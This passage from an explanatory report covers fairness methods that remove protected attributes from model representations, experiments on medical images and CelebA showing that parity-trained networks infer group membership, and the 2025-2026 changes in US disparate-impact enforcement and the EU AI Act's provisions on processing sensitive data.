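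Z being independent of A does not imply that Z depends only on $X_D$, because two features that each reveal A can cancel. Suppose disease severity D has the same distribution in men and women, but a spot on the scan is one unit brighter in men. The spot's brightness is $x_1=D+A$, and another part of the image shows the patient's sex, $x_2=A$. A network that keeps both numbers reveals sex, but one that keeps only the difference $x_1-x_2=D$ does not, and it predicts the diagnosis equally well. Removal is therefore effective and harmless here on identically distributed data. The artificial example of Zhang and colleagues, where the fair score gave the group a negative weight, relied on the same kind of cancellation.

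The conclusion still holds when recorded outcome rates differ between groups and the image reveals A, as chest X-rays nearly do for sex. A Z that keeps all the information about the diagnosis also keeps each patient's probability of a positive diagnosis. Marginal invariance rules this out for the same reason that it rules out calibration by group. Differences in prevalence and annotation usually lead to different recorded rates. A difference in presentation alone does not necessarily do so, and when the rates are the same, it may be possible to remove A without harm.

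The proof also assumes that ordinarily trained models don't encode information their task doesn't require. Elazar and Goldberg's networks encoded the race, sex and age of Twitter users even though these were unrelated to the task. Parikh and colleagues report that all the ordinarily trained models in their 2026 experiments encoded demographic information more strongly than accurate prediction required. Removing the excess can be harmless or even helpful. Louizos and colleagues, for example, recognized faces better after removing information about lighting direction. Jones and colleagues concede that removal could help when a model has too little data, but doubt that this matters for large networks trained on large datasets.

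### 660 training runs on medical images

Jones and colleagues then tested the argument on two collections of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal photographs. Pairing these collections with sex, race, age or skin type as the protected attribute gave eleven combinations. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions by changing half of the positive cases in one group, such as women or non-White patients. They blurred these images (presentation), dropped them (prevalence) or relabelled them as healthy (annotation). On every version, they compared ordinary training with an adversarial method and a class-conditional one, running each five times.

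When the training and test data were both unaltered, the adversarial method never clearly improved accuracy for either group, and often lowered it. This agrees with the theorem's conclusion.

With biased training data and unbiased test data, removing A helped the disadvantaged group mainly when presentation differed and A was easy to predict from the image. It helped little with the other two types of bias. Where A was hard to predict, removing it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the few features that revealed A were also signs of disease. The relationship between predictability and benefit was statistically significant, and the class-conditional method showed the same pattern.

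Dropping or relabelling positive cases makes the recorded outcome rates differ between groups, so marginal invariance also has to remove information about the disease. This may partly explain the weak results on prevalence and annotation, but it cannot fully explain them, because class-conditional invariance avoids that conflict and did no better. Removing protected attributes can help against biased labels, as Feng and colleagues showed in a test with falsified incomes, but patients in a medical dataset may lack the close counterparts in the other group that helped in that test.

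The runs also test current methods more than they test complete removal. Jones and colleagues chose settings at which the training adversary predicted A about as well as guessing would, but earlier sections showed that this is poor evidence that A is gone.

Blurring half the positive images in a group is a crude imitation of late diagnosis. A more realistic test would need biased training data and unbiased test data from the same setting, but an owner with enough unbiased data could train on that instead. Parikh and colleagues, who also simulated their changes in outcome rates, discuss another aim: changing a person's protected attribute while keeping everything else fixed should not change the prediction. This allows predictions to differ between groups when the disease does. The aim is hard to define for medical images because changing a patient's sex would also change their anatomy, and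 someone has to decide which of those changes count.

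## Using the attribute in training: data and anti-discrimination law

Nearly all these methods need the protected attribute A for the training data, even if they don't need it to make predictions. Many organizations don't have it. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race or sex outside mortgage lending. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has voted to propose ending the requirement that employers report their workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. An organization that does have the attribute may break the law by using it.

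### Missing, noisy and guessed attributes

The simplest remedy is to collect A for a small sample. Beutel and colleagues found that 500 people were enough to train their adversary, but checking the result takes more data. With 250 men and 250 women, and about 20 percent of each receiving a positive prediction, the margin of error on the parity gap is about ±7 percentage points.

Recorded attributes can also be wrong. Suppose 10 percent of the labels are wrong, purely at random, in an evenly split population. Then 90 percent of the people labelled as men are men, and so are 10 percent of those labelled as women. Write Ã for the recorded label. The gap that the owner measures is

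$$\text{measured gap}=\bigl[P(A=1\mid \tilde A=1)-P(A=1\mid \tilde A=0)\bigr]\times\text{true gap},$$

so a true gap of 20 points looks like 16. Small groups suffer more. If only 5 percent of people belong to group 1, most of those labelled as members are mistakes, and the same gap looks like 6 points. Random errors weaken the adversary's signal in the same way, but they don't change its target. A representation Z that is independent of the noisy label is also independent of A, as long as the labels are better than guessing.

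Guesses based on a proxy are more dangerous because their errors are not random. Suppose a lender guesses applicants' race from which of two neighbourhoods they live in, and trains a model until both neighbourhoods have the same approval rate. The neighbourhoods are equally large, and the approval rates are as follows:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood 1 (80% Black) | 45% | 70% | 50% |
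| Neighbourhood 2 (80% White) | 30% | 55% | 50% |
| Both | 42% | 58% | 50% |

The lender measures a gap of zero, but the true gap is 16 points. The model has compensated only for neighbourhood, and other features still reveal race within each neighbourhood.

A better guess uses the whole record and keeps the uncertainty. If the prediction depends only on X, then

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)=\frac{\mathbb E\bigl[\hat Y\,P(A=1\mid X)\bigr]}{\mathbb E\bigl[P(A=1\mid X)\bigr]},$$

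so an owner who knows the probability of A for every record can calculate the gap exactly without knowing anyone's actual group. The difficulty is estimating those probabilities, which takes a sample with real labels from the same population. When X says little about A, individual guesses will be poor, but an encoder that receives only X then has little to remove.

Artificial data can also help. Leteno and colleagues use artificial sentences and FairTFM uses artificial tables, though FairTFM's users still need the real attribute for their labelled rows.

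### Networks that infer the group

If the owner has A and uses it only in training, the finished model never receives it but may still take sex into account. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that image networks trained for demographic parity often did this.

The researchers took nine yes/no labels from the CelebA photographs, such as smiling, young and male, and used each in turn as the outcome and as the protected attribute, which gives 72 pairs. For each pair, they trained a standard image network 12 times, each with a different weight on a fairness penalty, the squared difference between the two groups' average scores. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from its last layer.

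In 71 of the 72 pairs, a heavier penalty went with a more accurate probe, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the outcome was attractiveness and the protected attribute was sex, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points, to 98 percent. (They left out networks that the penalty had reduced to giving almost everyone the same answer.)

This happens because the penalty compares only the groups' average scores, so the network can reduce it by giving one group a bonus. Zachary Lipton and colleagues had already proved that the most accurate classifier under a limit on the parity gap uses a different cut-off for each group. A network that doesn't receive A can imitate this if it can infer A from the photograph. Its final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer, so it can easily add a bonus for men if those numbers separate men from women. Ordinary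 training encourages this separation less.

### A network with two heads

To test this explanation, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that infers the group openly. It has two outputs, or heads, on the same last layer. One head, f, predicts the outcome, and the other, g, predicts the protected attribute, with values near 0 or 1. After training, a search on validation data finds two constants that give the most accurate combined score within a chosen parity gap:

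$$F(x)=f(x)+a_1\,g(x)+a_2 .$$

Suppose g is 1 for men and 0 for women, $a_1=1.2$ and $a_2=-0.6$, and the network says yes when F is positive. A man then needs an f above −0.6, and a woman needs one above 0.6. If both have an f of 0.3, only the man gets a yes.

Both heads are weighted sums of the same numbers, so their combination is one too, and the owner can merge them into a single head:

$$F(x)=(w_f+a_1w_g)\cdot z(x)+b_f+a_1b_g+a_2 .$$

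Here z(x) is the last layer, and each head has its own weights w and constant b. The merged network has the same architecture as one trained with the penalty, so no one can tell from its structure that it contains a group bonus.

The method cut the parity gap by 80 percent on all eight CelebA tasks, while the penalty did so on only one. With that reduction, the method's accuracy on the attractiveness task was 77.0 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for group-specific cut-offs that use each person's recorded sex.

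More importantly, it closely matched the networks trained with the penalty. Choosing $a_1$ and $a_2$ to imitate such a network reproduced its decisions about as well as retraining the network from a different random start. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of g from the fair network's score recovered the decisions of an ordinary network.

To see whose decisions depend on the inferred group, Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's g in the two-headed imitation with the median value for the other group. For the fairest attractiveness models, up to 30 percent of decisions changed, compared with about 7 percent when they merely retrained the network. For smiling, the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 to 10 points, and too few decisions changed to support a conclusion.

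This is good evidence that the penalty closes large gaps by applying a group bonus. The imitation is only about as faithful as a retrained network, so it can't identify with certainty any individual who lost out. Photographs also reveal sex almost perfectly, and a network for tabular data with weaker proxies could not apply such a bonus as precisely.

The experiments covered two versions of the penalty and another method called massaging, which changes the training labels of people near the cut-off until both groups have similar outcome rates. Massaging gave similar results, with up to 35 percent of decisions changing. In a smaller network, however, the probe's accuracy fell in 4 of 24 pairs as the labels changed. Lohaus and colleagues did not test adversaries on Z, variational autoencoders or transport penalties. They do not expect the finding to hold for fair representation learning, at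 least in the final representation, because those methods try to remove the attribute.

They leave open whether such an encoder infers the attribute in its earlier layers, but it might well do so. In the example of the scan with a bright spot, the encoder removed sex from Z by subtracting one indicator of it from another. A probe's failure to recover sex from Z therefore doesn't prove that the whole network treats men and women with otherwise similar records alike.

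### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification.

The standard example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, which excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants and was not significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, even without intent to discriminate.

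Congress wrote the procedure for disparate impact claims into Title VII in 1991. A worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. An employer could argue that a model using a fair representation is not equally effective because it is less accurate.

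The same 1991 law forbids using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, even to help a disadvantaged group. An employer may therefore face a disparate impact claim if it leaves a gap between groups alone, and a disparate treatment claim if it closes the gap in the wrong way.

### Using the attribute in design or in decisions

Lohaus and colleagues argue that many models trained for parity violate the rule against disparate treatment. Inferring someone's sex from a photograph and acting on it is still treating them according to their sex. Their two-headed network does this by design, because it applies a different decision cut-off to each inferred group. If a network trained with a penalty makes nearly the same decisions, they argue, courts should judge it in the same way, because courts accept evidence of systematic differences in treatment between similar people. They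 limit the argument to areas such as employment, education and housing, where they conclude that these methods are likely to be unlawful in many situations.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues defend using the protected attribute, A, to design a model. They argue that building fairness into the model before anyone applies is safer than changing people's scores afterwards. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows the risk of acting afterwards. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others, and the Supreme Court found that this was disparate treatment. A model designed in advance applies one fixed rule to everyone, and no applicant loses a result they had already earned.

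Lohaus and colleagues reply that this defence depends on not knowing how the model works. Once someone can show that the fixed rule contains a bonus for one group, it matters less when the bonus was added. The legal scholar Jason Bent goes further, arguing that using race in training together with a fairness constraint already shows an intent to treat races differently. Deborah Hellman, another legal scholar, thinks it can sometimes be acceptable to use a protected attribute even in the decision itself.

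The employer could also answer that the bonus may correct a mistake in the ordinary score f. If f was trained on biased ratings, a woman and a man with the same score may not be equally qualified, as the argument about the bonus assumes they are. Like the earlier argument for parity, this defence needs evidence that the ratings were biased.

Equalized odds, which aims at equally accurate decisions about each group, is easier to defend legally than a fixed share of positive decisions. Methods that adjust scores after the model produces them, or that use a separate encoder for each group, are the most exposed to legal challenge because they require a person's group to process their record.

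### Changes in US enforcement since 2025

The federal government has moved against disparate-impact claims. In 2025, Executive Order 14281 required all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed these rules from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Interior and Transportation departments followed, according to the National Law Review, and so did the Education Department, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

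The most important document for employment is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent. Under the opinion, employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

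The opinion also states that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, it would hardly matter that a model uses race only in training. If an employer trained an encoder to equalize hiring rates between races, the encoder would be suspect because of that purpose, whether or not anyone could find a group bonus in it.

The opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. But the EEOC has begun to act on the new policy. On June 30, it rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

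In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21. Under it, the bureau no longer uses disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

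But Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns that lenders can still be liable for unequal results under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its regulations on such liability, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports, but that would not change the act. In September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance stating that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

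As of December 2026, training a model for parity carries more risk from federal agencies than it did two years ago, but an unexplained gap between groups can still lead to a lawsuit. A model's owner can reduce both risks by using the protected attribute A to measure the model's errors in each group, then fixing causes such as poor data or irrelevant requirements.

### When EU law allows sensitive data

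In the EU, the owner must first establish that they may process the protected attribute A. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories and need only an ordinary legal basis. One exception covers processing under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the EU's AI Act contains such a provision for correcting bias.

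The original act gave this permission only to providers (developers) of high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that provision with a broader Article 4a, in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers deployers (organizations that use a system) and providers of other AI systems and models. In these added cases, the bias must be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

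Processing must always be exceptional and strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. The organization must also meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects privacy with up-to-date measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- It restricts and documents access.
- It does not give other parties the data or access to them.
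- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

An encoder that needs A only in training fits these conditions fairly well, since the owner can keep A private, release Z and then delete A. A method that adjusts finished scores needs each new person's group indefinitely, which is harder to reconcile with deletion. The first condition means that an owner should try artificial data, as Leteno and colleagues did, before using real people's ethnicity. If a probe can still recover ethnicity from Z, releasing Z may arguably give others the data that the owner has to keep private.

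The permission is available well before the main duties for high-risk systems, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says now begin in 2027 and 2028. Separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still in the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Article 4a only covers whether an organization may process the data. A hiring model that raises one group's scores would still have to comply with EU equality law. Lohaus and colleagues describe that law as more permissive than US law about correcting indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.
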